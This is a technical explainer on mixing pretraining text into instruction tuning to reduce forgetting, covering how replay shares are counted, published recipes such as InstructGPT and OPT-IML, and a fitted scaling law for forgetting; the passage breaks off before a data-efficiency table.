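# Replaying pretraining data during instruction tuning: effects on forgetting and output diversity

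## What instruction tuning does to a model, and what replay adds

Developers train large language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest, trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of general text, most of it from the web. Instruction tuning comes later and is much shorter. In this stage, a form of supervised fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model on pairs of an instruction and a suitable response, so that it answers requests instead of merely continuing the text. Some developers add a stage between the two, called mid-training, which mixes general text with selected high-quality data. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo-2 7B, an open model, was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens of web text and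 then mid-trained on 50 billion tokens, about half of them from the same web corpus.

Instruction tuning mostly makes a model's knowledge easier to access. A pretrained model often needs a carefully engineered prompt to produce information it has learned, as *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) points out, while a tuned model responds to a plain question. The same paper compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after instruction tuning and found moderate gains and moderate losses, with smaller losses in larger models. One remedy for the losses is replay, in which developers keep training the model on data from an earlier stage, or a substitute for that data, while it learns the new material.

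### A document and an instruction pair

A short web document might read: "The Loire rises in the Massif Central, flows north and then west, and reaches the Atlantic at Saint-Nazaire. At about 1,000 kilometres it is the longest river in France." This is raw text, with no instruction, response or chat markers. Pretraining trains the model to predict every token of it. At each position, the model uses the preceding text to assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average loss.

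An instruction pair on the same subject might join the instruction "Which river is the longest in France?" to the response "The Loire, at about 1,000 kilometres." Before training, software wraps the pair in a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The same markers surround every later conversation with the model. Many recipes also use loss masking, which computes the loss on the response tokens only. The model reads the instruction as context and does not learn to produce it. For an instruction x and a response y of n tokens, the loss is

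L = −(1/n) · Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), summed over the n response tokens.

The formula is the same for a raw document, except that x is empty and y is the whole text. In this example, the loss covers roughly forty tokens of the document and roughly ten of the instruction pair. That difference in length matters a good deal when people report how much they replayed.

The tokens at the start of a prompt strongly affect what an instruction-tuned model writes. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), researchers gave an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model only the marker that opens a user's turn and treated what it wrote next as an instruction. They did this 100,000 times to approximate the instructions in the model's original tuning set. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only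 the beginning-of-sequence token, with no chat markers, and it produced text resembling pretraining data. Instruction tuning had evidently left the model able to write this kind of text, at least in a model of that size. The same weights produce both raw text and chat text, but training on one does not necessarily protect the model's behaviour on the other.

### Forgetting and output narrowing

Forgetting means that further training makes a model worse at something it could do before. Researchers measure it as a rise in loss, usually next-token loss on pretraining text, or as a drop in task score. Output narrowing means that a model's answers become less varied when it is sampled repeatedly on the same prompt.

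An invented example shows the difference between forgetting and narrowing. Suppose a model, asked to name a French river, answers Loire 30% of the time, Seine 30%, Rhône 25% and Garonne 15%. After tuning, it answers Seine 97% of the time and divides the rest among the other three. Every answer is still right, so an accuracy test would show no change, but a user who wanted ten different suggestions would be worse off. Suppose instead that tuning leaves the model answering Loire, Rhône, Thames and Danube equally often. Its answers are at least as varied as before, but half of them are wrong. Forgetting reduces the total probability the model puts on acceptable answers, while narrowing concentrates that probability on fewer of them. Evidence that replay prevents forgetting is therefore not evidence that it prevents narrowing, which must be measured separately.

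The amount of forgetting can vary widely depending on how it is measured. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on short answers to questions about new facts. Averaged over the three models and two subject areas, accuracy fell by 45 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and content, but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that they scored from the probabilities of the answer options. The median response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. The models had probably kept most of their knowledge but stopped answering at length and in the requested form. Shorter answers are not necessarily less diverse, since a model could give twenty different one-line replies to the same prompt. The study did not set out to measure variety across repeated samples.

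### From rehearsal to replay

The problem is older than language models. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) summarises a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it had learned them thoroughly, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. The network's accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth trial. People who learn two lists of word pairs in succession also forget some of the first list, but gradually. French attributed the abrupt forgetting in networks to their storing everything in a single set of weights, which is also what lets them generalise.

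Not all of that loss was permanent. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old items and found that a network that no longer got any of them right could often relearn them very quickly. Later work also found cases of deeper forgetting. The same distinction applies to language models, where a lower score may mean that the model has lost knowledge or only that it responds differently.

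The obvious fix was to mix some of the old items in with the new ones, which researchers called rehearsal. Several groups tried different ways of choosing the old items, and all of these methods reduced forgetting. In 1995, Robins studied the harder case in which the old items are no longer available. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and used these input-output pairs, which he called pseudopatterns, for rehearsal. They worked less well than the real items but still prevented much of the forgetting.

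He, Liu and Cho (2019), in *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, applied rehearsal to a pretrained text generator. They pretrained a transformer on 100 million sentences of news and then fine-tuned it on much smaller collections of dialogue. Their method, mix-review, adds a fresh random subset of the pretraining text to the dialogue data on each pass. With 100,000 dialogue utterances and a mix-ratio of 4, it adds 400,000 pretraining utterances on the first pass, and a decay setting reduces that number on later passes. To test what the models had retained, He and colleagues prompted them about 2016's trending search terms and scored the overlap between their replies and reference descriptions. On a measure of matching word pairs, the pretrained model scored 0.347. After training on one of the dialogue sets, the model scored 0.162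 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.261 with mix-review. The pretrained model was given news-style prompts and the fine-tuned models dialogue-style ones, so some of the drop from 0.347 may come from the change of prompt. The comparison between the two fine-tuned models avoids this problem because both were given dialogue-style prompts.

### Which old data

"Replay" can mean training again on stored samples that the model has already seen, which is called exact replay, or training on fresh samples from the same distribution. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, call the second practice "distributional replay" and prefer it because web text is abundant enough that samples don't need to be reused. The difference matters most when the store is small. A model trained repeatedly on the same thousand documents can memorise them, so that its loss on those documents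 stays low while its loss on other documents of the same kind rises. Fresh samples avoid this problem. When the corpus has trillions of tokens, the distinction matters little, because a short tuning run will rarely repeat a document.

Outsiders often cannot do either, since most developers of open-weight models keep their pretraining data private. They can instead replay similar text from a public corpus. *DACP* (2025), a study of further pretraining for summarising phone conversations, used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages. Outsiders can also use self-generated replay, in which the model generates the replay data before or during the new training. This method descends from Robins's pseudopatterns. Jupiter-N's developers used both kinds of replay, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). They combined a subset of Nemotron 3 Super's public post-training data with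 new text generated by the unmodified model, and they could steer the new text towards the abilities they most wanted to keep.

Replaying public text in place of a model's original pretraining data can also increase forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and replayed text from the pretraining corpus of a different model, OLMo 3. Ordinary next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Using the same text only to keep the tuned model's predictions close to its original ones almost eliminated forgetting. The paper tentatively suggests that next-token training on OLMo 3's text made the model learn another new distribution. The result covers only one small model and one task, but it is a reason not to assume that any general web text is equivalent to the original data.

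### The mixed objective

Write L_tune for the average loss on the tuning data and L_pre for the average loss on pretraining text. Before each training sequence, the program makes a random choice. With probability p it draws a sequence of pretraining text, and with probability 1 − p it draws a tuning example. The expected loss is the average over the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

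L_mix = (1 − p) · L_tune + p · L_pre

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, derive the loss in this form. Dividing it by 1 − p changes its scale and leaves its minimum where it was, which gives

L_tune + λ · L_pre, with λ = p / (1 − p).

Training still minimises the tuning loss, plus a penalty for doing badly on the old text. This penalty is a regulariser, a term that restrains the model instead of teaching it the target task (whatever the current tuning stage is meant to teach). Its strength λ is about 0.01 when p is 1%, and 1 when p is 50%. The mix-ratio of He and colleagues is the same quantity as λ, so their usual value of 4 corresponds to a p of 80%.

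Replay selectively restrains weight changes that raise L_pre. A pretrained model is already near a minimum of L_pre, so the replayed text has little effect on the weights at the start of tuning, provided that it resembles the pretraining data. As tuning moves the weights in directions that raise L_pre, the gradient from the replayed text opposes that movement, most strongly where the loss rises most steeply. Tuning can still change the weights freely in directions that don't affect this loss.

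A penalty on distance from the old weights needs no old data, but in its simplest form it treats all weight changes of the same size alike, including those that wouldn't worsen the model's predictions on the old text. A penalty on distance from the old outputs compares the tuned model's next-token probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original. This preserves the original's predictions on whichever texts the developer picks, whereas replay trains the model to predict the words that actually come next in the old text.

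In both sets of experiments, replay reduced overfitting, as regularisers usually do. A model overfits when it memorises a small training set and does worse on new examples. He et al. found that mix-review narrowed the gap between loss on the training dialogues and loss on unseen ones, and that penalising distance from the old weights had a weaker effect. Bethune et al., who also fitted a scaling law for forgetting, found that adding a little pretraining text could lower the best loss on unseen target data, especially in small models. But their target data were raw text from domains such as emails and court opinions, so the loss on every token counted. Their measurements may therefore not hold for instruction pairs, even though the algebra is the same.

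### Why reported shares are hard to compare

The replay fraction is the share of training given to replayed data, and its meaning depends on what is counted. In the formula above, p is a fraction of sequences, and L_tune and L_pre are averages over sequences, but training programs often average in other ways.

A batch of 100 sequences might contain five raw-text sequences with 2,048 loss-bearing tokens each and 95 instruction examples with 100 response tokens each. If loss masking excludes the instructions from the loss, the raw text contributes 5 × 2,048 = 10,240 loss-bearing tokens and the instruction examples contribute 95 × 100 = 9,500. Raw text is therefore 5% of the examples but about 52% of the loss-bearing tokens. Two further counts are possible if the instruction and its markers take up another 100 tokens per example.

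| What one counts | Share of raw text |
|---|---|
| Examples | 5% |
| Loss-bearing tokens | 52% |
| All tokens processed | 35% |
| Windows of 2,048 tokens after packing | 33% |

The raw text's influence on the model depends on how the program averages the loss. If it averages over all 19,740 loss-bearing tokens, raw text has 52% of the weight in the loss. With per-example averaging, it averages within each sequence first and then across the 100 sequences, so raw text has 5% of the weight. Each response token then counts about twenty times as much as a token of raw text.

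Some programs split the sequences into small batches, average the loss over the tokens in each batch, and then average the results. With twenty batches of five sequences, the weight of raw text depends on how the five raw documents are distributed. It is 5% if they are all in the same batch and about 21% if each is in a different one.

To avoid wasting computation on padding, many programs pack short examples end to end into windows of fixed length, which can change raw text's share of the training signal again. Ten of the 200-token instruction examples fit into a window of 2,048 tokens, so the 95 examples occupy ten windows, alongside five windows of raw text. A program that averages per window now gives raw text a third of the weight, while one that averages over all loss-bearing tokens still gives it 52%. If the developer instead sets the share at 5% of packed windows, each instruction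 window carries about 1,000 response tokens, and raw text supplies only about 10% of the loss-bearing tokens. With "5% replay", raw text can thus supply anywhere from 5% to 52% of the training signal.

Published work uses most of these conventions. Bethune and colleagues count sequences, but counting tokens would give nearly the same result because both of their sources are raw text cut to the same length. Kotha and Liang count update steps in the tuning stage. *DACP* counts tokens, with 25 billion of replay and 25 billion from the new domain, and He and colleagues count utterances. These measures can differ widely within a single experiment. In the recipe of Shi and colleagues, each update has 32 new question-answer pairs and 32 replayed responses, so replay is 50% by sequences. The new answers average about 30 tokens and the original models' answers to general instructions about 340, so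 replay makes up roughly 92% of the response tokens. But the program averages the loss per sequence and multiplies the replay part by 0.25, so replay carries 20% of the total loss weight.

A replay percentage also doesn't show whether the replayed text was added to the tuning data or replaced some of it. Kotha and Liang note that with a replay fraction of r, a model needs 1/(1 − r) times as many steps to train on the same amount of target data. It needs about 1% more steps when r is 1% and twice as many when r is 50%. If the number of steps is fixed, a larger replay fraction means less training on the target task, so a poor result on that task may be due more to the reduced training than to any conflict with the replayed text.

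### Four views on what to replay

Bethune and colleagues hold that a few per cent of pretraining text is enough, and give 1% as a rule of thumb. Kotha and Liang argue that replay also improves performance on the target task itself, which would make it useful even to a developer who does not mind forgetting. Kalra and colleagues hold that a model needs a large share of old data to keep its general ability while it learns something new. That share was 60% to 70% in their experiments with mathematics, and they hold that the right share depends on the case. Shi and colleagues emphasize the kind of data. They replay the model's own answers to general instructions, inside the chat template, because that is how people use an assistant.

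## The view that a few per cent of pretraining text is enough

Developers were adding small amounts of pretraining text to instruction tuning before anyone had measured how much a model needs. Three recipes from 2022 and 2023 used between 5% and 10%, but came with little evidence about forgetting. In 2025, Bethune and colleagues based their 1% rule on 1,500 tuning runs that measured forgetting directly, though they tuned the models on raw text rather than instruction data.

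### Recipes from 2022 and 2023

OpenAI built the InstructGPT models from GPT-3, a large pretrained model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervised step, in which GPT-3 learned from about 12,700 prompts with human-written answers. A reinforcement learning step then trained the model to produce responses that a separate reward model scored highly. Both steps included pretraining text, but in very different amounts.

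In the supervised step, Ouyang and colleagues made two passes through the written answers and mixed in 10% pretraining data because, they said, this helped the reinforcement learning that followed. They had tried 0%, 10% and 50%, with one pass and with two, and had asked people to rate the models after reinforcement learning. The 10% mix stood out, but they add that the final performance did not seem sensitive to the choice. They do not specify what the 10% is a share of. Their prompts and answers together averaged about 450 tokens. If the 10% refers to examples, and each pretraining example filled the model's 2,048-token window, pretraining text made up about a third of all the tokens.

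InstructGPT is a precedent for using a small share of pretraining text only in its supervised step, because its reinforcement learning step used far more. For every response the model produced during reinforcement learning, OpenAI added eight pretraining examples and multiplied their gradient by 27.8. This reduced the decline that models trained without the added text had shown on reading-comprehension tests such as SQuADv2 and DROP. With four examples per response instead of eight, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training.

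OpenAI also trained a purely supervised model, with 16 passes through the written answers and no mention of pretraining text. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, it scored 57.7 on SQuADv2, against 64.3 for GPT-3, and 15.8 on DROP, against 27.5. When the prompt included worked examples, the difference on DROP disappeared (35.9 against 35.3), so at least some of that loss came from how the model responded and not from what it knew. Replay should prevent losses like these. But Ouyang and colleagues don't report these scores for the model with the 10% mix before its reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether 10% was enough to prevent them.

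In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) varied the share more systematically. They had noticed that updates on pretraining text made training more stable, and wanted to know how these updates affected performance. They tuned OPT-30B, Meta's pretrained model with 30 billion parameters, on about 1,500 language tasks. Each model received 4,000 updates, of which 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% used pretraining text. The text came from the last portion of OPT's own corpus, which the model had seen only once. The loss covered every token of this text but only the answer tokens of the instruction examples. They tested each model with the instruction alone (zero-shot) and with five worked examples in the prompt (five-shot).

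| Updates on pretraining text | Average score, zero-shot | Average score, five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.0 | 57.6 |
| 1% | 45.1 | 58.1 |
| 5% | 45.5 | 59.4 |
| 10% | 45.5 | 59.1 |
| 50% | 44.8 | 57.4 |

They chose 5%, which had the best overall average, for their final models. The advantage is small and comes entirely from the five-shot tests. The zero-shot average was highest with no pretraining text. About 70% of the 1.8-point gain in the five-shot average came from two of the ten task categories, reasoning and one of the two groups of question-answering tasks. Zero-shot accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 41.5% without pretraining text to 39.0% at 5% and 37.2% at 50%. The evaluation used 250 examples per task, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

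The decline at 50% is also hard to interpret. With the total fixed at 4,000 updates, the 50% model had only 2,000 on instructions, and may have done worse for that reason alone. What the experiment does support is that a developer can give 5% or 10% of the updates to pretraining text without much harm to the average score. It did not measure loss on pretraining text, so it offers no direct evidence that these shares prevent forgetting. (They also affected the form of the answers, which is a matter of cost.)

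Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, replayed data from two earlier training stages during instruction tuning. They started from Llama 2, a general model, trained it on 500 billion tokens that were mostly code, and then tuned it on instructions for about 5 billion tokens. During instruction tuning, 6% of the data came from the code collection and 2% from a collection of ordinary text. They called this rehearsal and used it to keep the model from getting worse at coding and at understanding language. If the percentages count tokens, the replayed data came to about 300 million tokens of code and 100 million of text.

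After this tuning, the models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters mostly kept their coding ability. On two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, they solved more problems at the first attempt in five of six comparisons. The exception was the 34-billion model on HumanEval, which fell from 48.8% to 41.5%. With a hundred attempts per problem, all three solved slightly more of HumanEval but less of MBPP, where the smallest model fell from 82.5% to 76.8%. Narrower output would raise first-attempt scores and lower hundred-attempt scores, as happened on MBPP. But the experiments Rozière and colleagues list test other parts of the recipe, such as long inputs and machine-generated instructions. Without a model tuned on the same instructions and no rehearsal, it's impossible to tell how much the 8% of rehearsal data contributed.

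### A scaling law for forgetting

The evidence for 1% is different because it comes from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit a scaling law to many small experiments and use it to predict the results of larger ones. Bethune and colleagues wanted a scaling law for forgetting that included the share of replayed text.

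The researchers pretrained five models, with 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters, on the web corpus RedPajama-V2, using roughly 100 tokens per parameter. They then tuned each model separately on 12 kinds of text from the Pile, a public collection that includes scientific papers, emails, computer code and parliamentary proceedings. They limited the tuning text to 300,000, 900,000, 3 million, 9 million or 30 million tokens to imitate a developer with little data. Fresh pretraining text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the sequences. Testing every combination took 1,500 runs.

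Every run lasted 12,000 steps. The loss on unseen text from the target domain first fell, then rose again as the model memorised its small training set. Bethune and colleagues took their measurements at the lowest point, where a developer who watched this loss would stop. The loss on pretraining text typically rose throughout the run, and they used that rise as their measure of forgetting. The law they fitted is

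L_pt = L0 + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

L_pt is the loss on pretraining text after tuning, and L0 is the same loss before tuning. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct tokens in the tuning data, and p is the share of replayed sequences. The other letters are positive constants whose values differ between domains.

The middle term is the part of the forgetting that depends on the experiment. It grows with D because a model with more tuning data takes more steps to reach its best loss on the target domain, and so moves further from its pretrained weights. It shrinks as N grows, and Bethune and colleagues suggest this is because a large model has enough capacity to learn the new text while keeping most of what it learned in pretraining, whereas a small one has to divide its capacity between the two.

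In the law, replay multiplies model size by 1 + B·p. With B = 544 and p = 1%, for example, this factor is 6.44, so the middle term is the same as for a model 6.44 times as large without replay. Bethune and colleagues' explanation is that tuning reserves a fraction p of the parameters for the old text, and that these parameters are B times as efficient because the model's features already suit that text. They did not test this explanation separately, and the law could predict well even if the explanation were wrong.

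E is a small rise in loss, 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain, that remains no matter how much pretraining text the developer replays. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Pretraining ended with a very low learning rate, which lets a model reach a slightly better solution. Tuning used a constant rate about three times as high, which undoes some of that benefit even if the model trains only on pretraining text.

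### What 1% achieves

Take the 41-million-parameter model and 9 million tokens of scientific papers from the Arxiv part of the Pile. For this domain A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. Without replay, the calculation goes as follows:

- D^β = 9,000,000^0.30 ≈ 122
- N^α = 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 430,000
- A · D^β / N^α = 1,523 × 122 / 430,000 ≈ 0.43

At p = 1%, the denominator grows by a factor of 6.44^0.74, or about 4.0, and the middle term drops to about 0.11. The same calculation for all the shares in the experiment gives these values:

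| Replayed sequences | Middle term | Total rise in loss, with E |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.49 means that the model's probability for the correct next token falls by 39% on (geometric) average. A rise of 0.17 means a fall of 16%. The first percentage point of replay removes about two thirds of the total rise in loss, and the next four points remove roughly another seventh of the total.

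These diminishing returns follow from the form of the law. When B·p is much smaller than 1, replay has little effect. When it is much larger than 1, the middle term is roughly proportional to p^(−α), and each doubling of the share reduces it by about 40% in this domain. The changeover comes around p = 1/B, or 0.18% for Arxiv papers, where replay has the same effect as doubling the size of the model. Across the 12 domains, B ranges from 263 to 9,135, so the changeover lies between 0.01% and 0.38%. A share of 1% is well above this range, which is the best reason to think that the rule isn't peculiar to one kind of text.

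The benefit still varies widely. At 1% replay, the middle term shrinks by a factor of (1 + 0.01·B)^α. The table gives this factor for six of the domains, along with the middle term for the same small model and 9 million tokens of tuning text.

| Tuning text | Reduction factor at 1% | Middle term at 0% | Middle term at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics (maths problems) | 28 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| EuroParl (parliamentary proceedings) | 9.0 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
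| GitHub (computer code) | 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Arxiv (scientific papers) | 4.0 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia in English | 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Maths problems look very little like the web text the models began with, and Wikipedia articles look a good deal like it. Replay helps most where the model would otherwise forget most. As a result, the domains end up much closer together than they began. In all 12, the middle term for this model at 1% is between 0.04 and 0.11. (The published exponents have only two decimals, so these values could be off by 10% to 20%.)

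Replay on this scale also caused almost no increase in loss on the target text. Bethune and colleagues fitted a second law to predict this loss and left out the replay share, p, because it made so little difference. The law's average error was still 0.89%. However, the models needed more steps to reach their lowest target loss as p increased.

The 1% replay also used little pretraining text in absolute terms. In one run, the model reached its best target loss after about 1,800 steps. Each step used 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so 1% replay came to roughly 600,000 tokens. Bethune and colleagues then restricted the smallest model to a fixed store of between 32,000 and 3.2 million pretraining tokens, reused as needed. With little tuning data, even a very small store worked well. With a lot of tuning data, training lasted longer, the model went through the store many times and memorised it,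 and the loss on other pretraining text rose. An outside developer with a modest sample of the original corpus could therefore follow the 1% rule in a short tuning run but might need a larger sample for a long one.

### How far to trust the law

The law seems to fit very well, with an average error of 0.49% in its predictions of the pretraining loss. The error rose to 1.05% in a version without the starting loss L0, and to more than 0.82% in one that added the effects of model size and data instead of multiplying them. In a harder test, Bethune and colleagues fitted the constants using only the three smaller models and at most 3 million tuning tokens. They then predicted the results for the two larger models with 9 million and 30 million tokens, with an average error of 0.83%.

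But these percentages refer to the whole loss, and forgetting, the law's middle term, is only a small part of it. If the loss is about 3, an error of 0.83% is 0.025. That is minor for the smallest model trained on 9 million tokens of Arxiv papers, where the middle term is 0.43. For the largest model trained on the same tokens, the law predicts a middle term of 0.034 without replay and 0.009 with 1% replay. The predicted benefit of replay is therefore 0.025, the same size as the average error. The law therefore gives much better evidence that small models need replay than it does of how much a larger model gains.

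The constant E also matters more in larger models. For the largest model in this example, the total rise is about 0.094 without replay and 0.069 with 1% replay, a reduction of about a quarter. Whether that counts as preventing forgetting depends on what E represents. If Bethune and colleagues are right about the learning rate, a final period of training at a lower rate might remove most of E, and the model would have lost no particular knowledge.

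The experiment also stopped at 5%. The loss on pretraining text kept falling as the share rose to that level, without reaching a threshold, so "enough" is a judgement about diminishing returns. A developer who needs to keep almost all of a model's original ability could reasonably choose 5% over 1% from the same results.

### From raw text to instruction pairs

Bethune and colleagues' definition of fine-tuning includes instruction tuning, and they cite InstructGPT's recipe as an example, but all 12 of their tuning sets are raw text. Nobody appears to have fitted their law to instruction pairs, and there is no obvious way to guess the constants, since B alone varies about 35-fold among ordinary kinds of text.

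The 1% also becomes ambiguous, because instruction examples are much shorter than documents and the rule does not specify whether to count examples or tokens. With 100 response tokens per example and 2,048 tokens per document, documents that make up 1% of the examples supply about 17% of the loss-bearing tokens. To keep documents at 1% of those tokens, the developer would have to add only one for about every 2,000 instruction examples, roughly a twentieth as many.

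Other studies suggest that parts of the law carry over. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions. Accuracy on MMLU fell less when the model made more passes through the same examples than when it trained on more examples, which agrees with the law's prediction that forgetting grows with the amount of distinct tuning data. The law also predicts that larger models forget less, and *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* found this after instruction tuning. However, the same paper found that size reduced forgetting only marginally in models that had continued pretraining on specialised text, which is closer to what Bethune and colleagues did. In the law, by contrast, going from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters divides the middle term for Arxiv papers by almost 13. Either the effect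 of size levels off in larger models or it shows up less in test scores than in loss. Neither study provides evidence about B, the constant on which the 1% rule depends.

A more serious gap is that the law has no term for the length of pretraining, because all five models in the original experiments were trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. Developers now train many models for much longer. OLMo-2 7B was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or nearly 600 per parameter, and *Forgetting in Language Models* puts the upper end of current practice at 60,000 per parameter.

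That paper found that longer pretraining makes forgetting worse. In one experiment, researchers pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English for different lengths of time, then trained them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. The longer a model had trained on English, the more English it forgot. A strong penalty for changing the model's predictions on English text reduced this forgetting. But under such a penalty, the smallest models and those with the longest pretraining failed to reach the Spanish target even after 100 passes through the data. The paper's explanation is that a model can store only about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, and that these models had little room left.

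If that is right, no replay share is enough for a model near its capacity limit, because anything new it learns must displace something old, and replay can only shift the balance between the two. The models in this experiment were extremely small, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 tokens per parameter may be far below its limit. Still, the 1% rule comes from models with spare capacity, and it is least certain for small models with very long pretraining, which are common because they need little compute to run.

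The learning rate and the stopping point could also change the required share. Bethune and colleagues used a single tuning rate in their main runs, one thirtieth of the highest pretraining rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that lower tuning rates reduce forgetting with or without replay but require proportionally more steps. It also reports that replay allows a high rate without much forgetting. A developer who tunes quickly at a high rate is therefore likely to depend on replay more than the 1,500 runs suggest.

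Instruction tuners also don't always stop training when the loss on unseen examples is lowest. Ouyang and colleagues selected their supervised comparison models by reward model score because it predicted people's preferences better than the loss did. In Bethune and colleagues' runs, forgetting continued to grow after the target loss reached its minimum, so a developer who trains past that point can expect more forgetting than the law predicts.

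They measured forgetting as average loss on web text, which can hide a large change in one skill. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, collapsed while MMLU barely moved. Very little web text consists of answers to instructions about format, so a model could lose that skill while its loss on web pages hardly changed, and 1% replay of web pages would do little to preserve it. The rule is therefore more plausible for protecting what a model learned in pretraining than what it learned in an earlier round of instruction tuning.

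Experiments in which replay almost eliminated forgetting often used much more than a few per cent. In one that closely resembles the original setting, *Forgetting in Language Models* pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, about 150 per parameter, and then tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Next-token training on the old text prevented nearly as much forgetting as penalising changes in the model's predictions. But each step combined a full batch of old text with a batch of new text and gave the old text ten times the weight, so λ in the mixed objective was 10, which corresponds to a p of 91%.

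The Verilog experiment in the same paper comes closest to a test on an instruction-tuned model. It used about 200,000 pairs of a description and the matching code, and measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Every step also included a full batch of replay, so the harm from another model's pretraining text was observed at a share far above 1%. The experiment did not test a small share, which would presumably reduce both the harm and any benefit. A developer who has the original pretraining data can try 1% with almost no extra compute, but one who has only a substitute corpus would first need to check whether next-token training on it lowers forgetting at all.

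## The view that replay also improves the instruction task itself

Bethune and colleagues treat replay as a way to protect old abilities while barely reducing performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang claim that it also improves the new task. If this holds for instruction data, developers should choose the share of replayed data that gives the best results on the instruction task, even if a smaller share would prevent forgetting. An alternative is to put some of the instruction data into pretraining, which may bring a larger gain, but only developers who control pretraining can do this.

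### The controlled experiment

Kotha and Liang pretrained small models so that they could vary every stage. Each model had 150 million parameters and trained on roughly 4 billion tokens, in 1,024 steps of about 4 million tokens each. The general text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The target data were 4 million tokens from one of three collections: Flan (language tasks written as instructions), FineMath (mathematical text) or StarCoder (computer code). Flan is the closest to C4 because it contains the most natural language. StarCoder is the furthest because C4 leaves out any page with curly brackets to exclude code.

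Four million tokens is a realistic size for a set of instructions with human-written answers. InstructGPT's 12,700 prompts and answers, at about 450 tokens each, came to 5.7 million.

The baseline imitates standard fine-tuning by training the model on C4 first and then only on target data. Each stage has its own learning-rate schedule, and the optimiser starts afresh in the second stage, as it usually does when someone tunes a downloaded model. Kotha and Liang tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the target data. The models could train for up to 64 passes, of one step each, before the loss on unseen target text began to rise. Bethune and colleagues observed the same U-shaped curve.

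The replay runs mixed C4 into the second stage and shortened the first stage to match. With a replay fraction of 50%, the 64 target steps need a second stage of 128 steps, which leaves 896 steps for pretraining instead of the 960 used without replay. At 87.5%, each stage lasts 512 steps. In every case, the model gets 960 steps of C4 and 64 steps of target data. Replay in this design adds no data or computation, so any gain must come from the new order of training or from the longer second stage, which stretches that stage's learning-rate schedule.

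### How to compute data efficiency

Models this small do no better than chance on most tests, so Kotha and Liang compared them by their loss on unseen target text. A small difference in loss is hard to interpret, and they converted it into an amount of data as follows:

1. They trained reference models on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens, with 32 passes over the target data and the target text spread evenly through training.
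2. They fitted the curve L(D) = a·D^b + c to the results. L is the loss, D is the number of distinct target tokens, and a, b and c are fitted constants.
3. For any other training method, they found the value of D at which the curve gives that method's loss. This is the method's effective data.
4. They divided the effective data of one method by that of another. The ratio is the gain in data efficiency.

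Suppose the reference curve gives losses of 3.00, 2.87 and 2.76 at 4, 8 and 16 million tokens. If standard fine-tuning on 4 million tokens reaches a loss of 2.87, its effective data is 8 million tokens. If fine-tuning with replay on the same tokens reaches 2.76, its effective data is 16 million tokens, so replay has a data efficiency of 2×.

Kotha and Liang interpret a gain of 2× to mean that the baseline would need twice as much target data to match the better method. This is exact only if doubling the baseline's data doubles its effective data. They compared both losses against the curve for the reference models, which mix in the target data from the start, and did not run the baseline with more data, so the multipliers are best treated as a common scale for comparing methods.

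### What replay gained

The table gives the data-efficiency gains for all three targets. The first two columns of figures are relative to standard fine-tuning. The last two are relative to a stronger mid-training baseline, which uses one learning-rate schedule for the whole run and puts the target data at the end.

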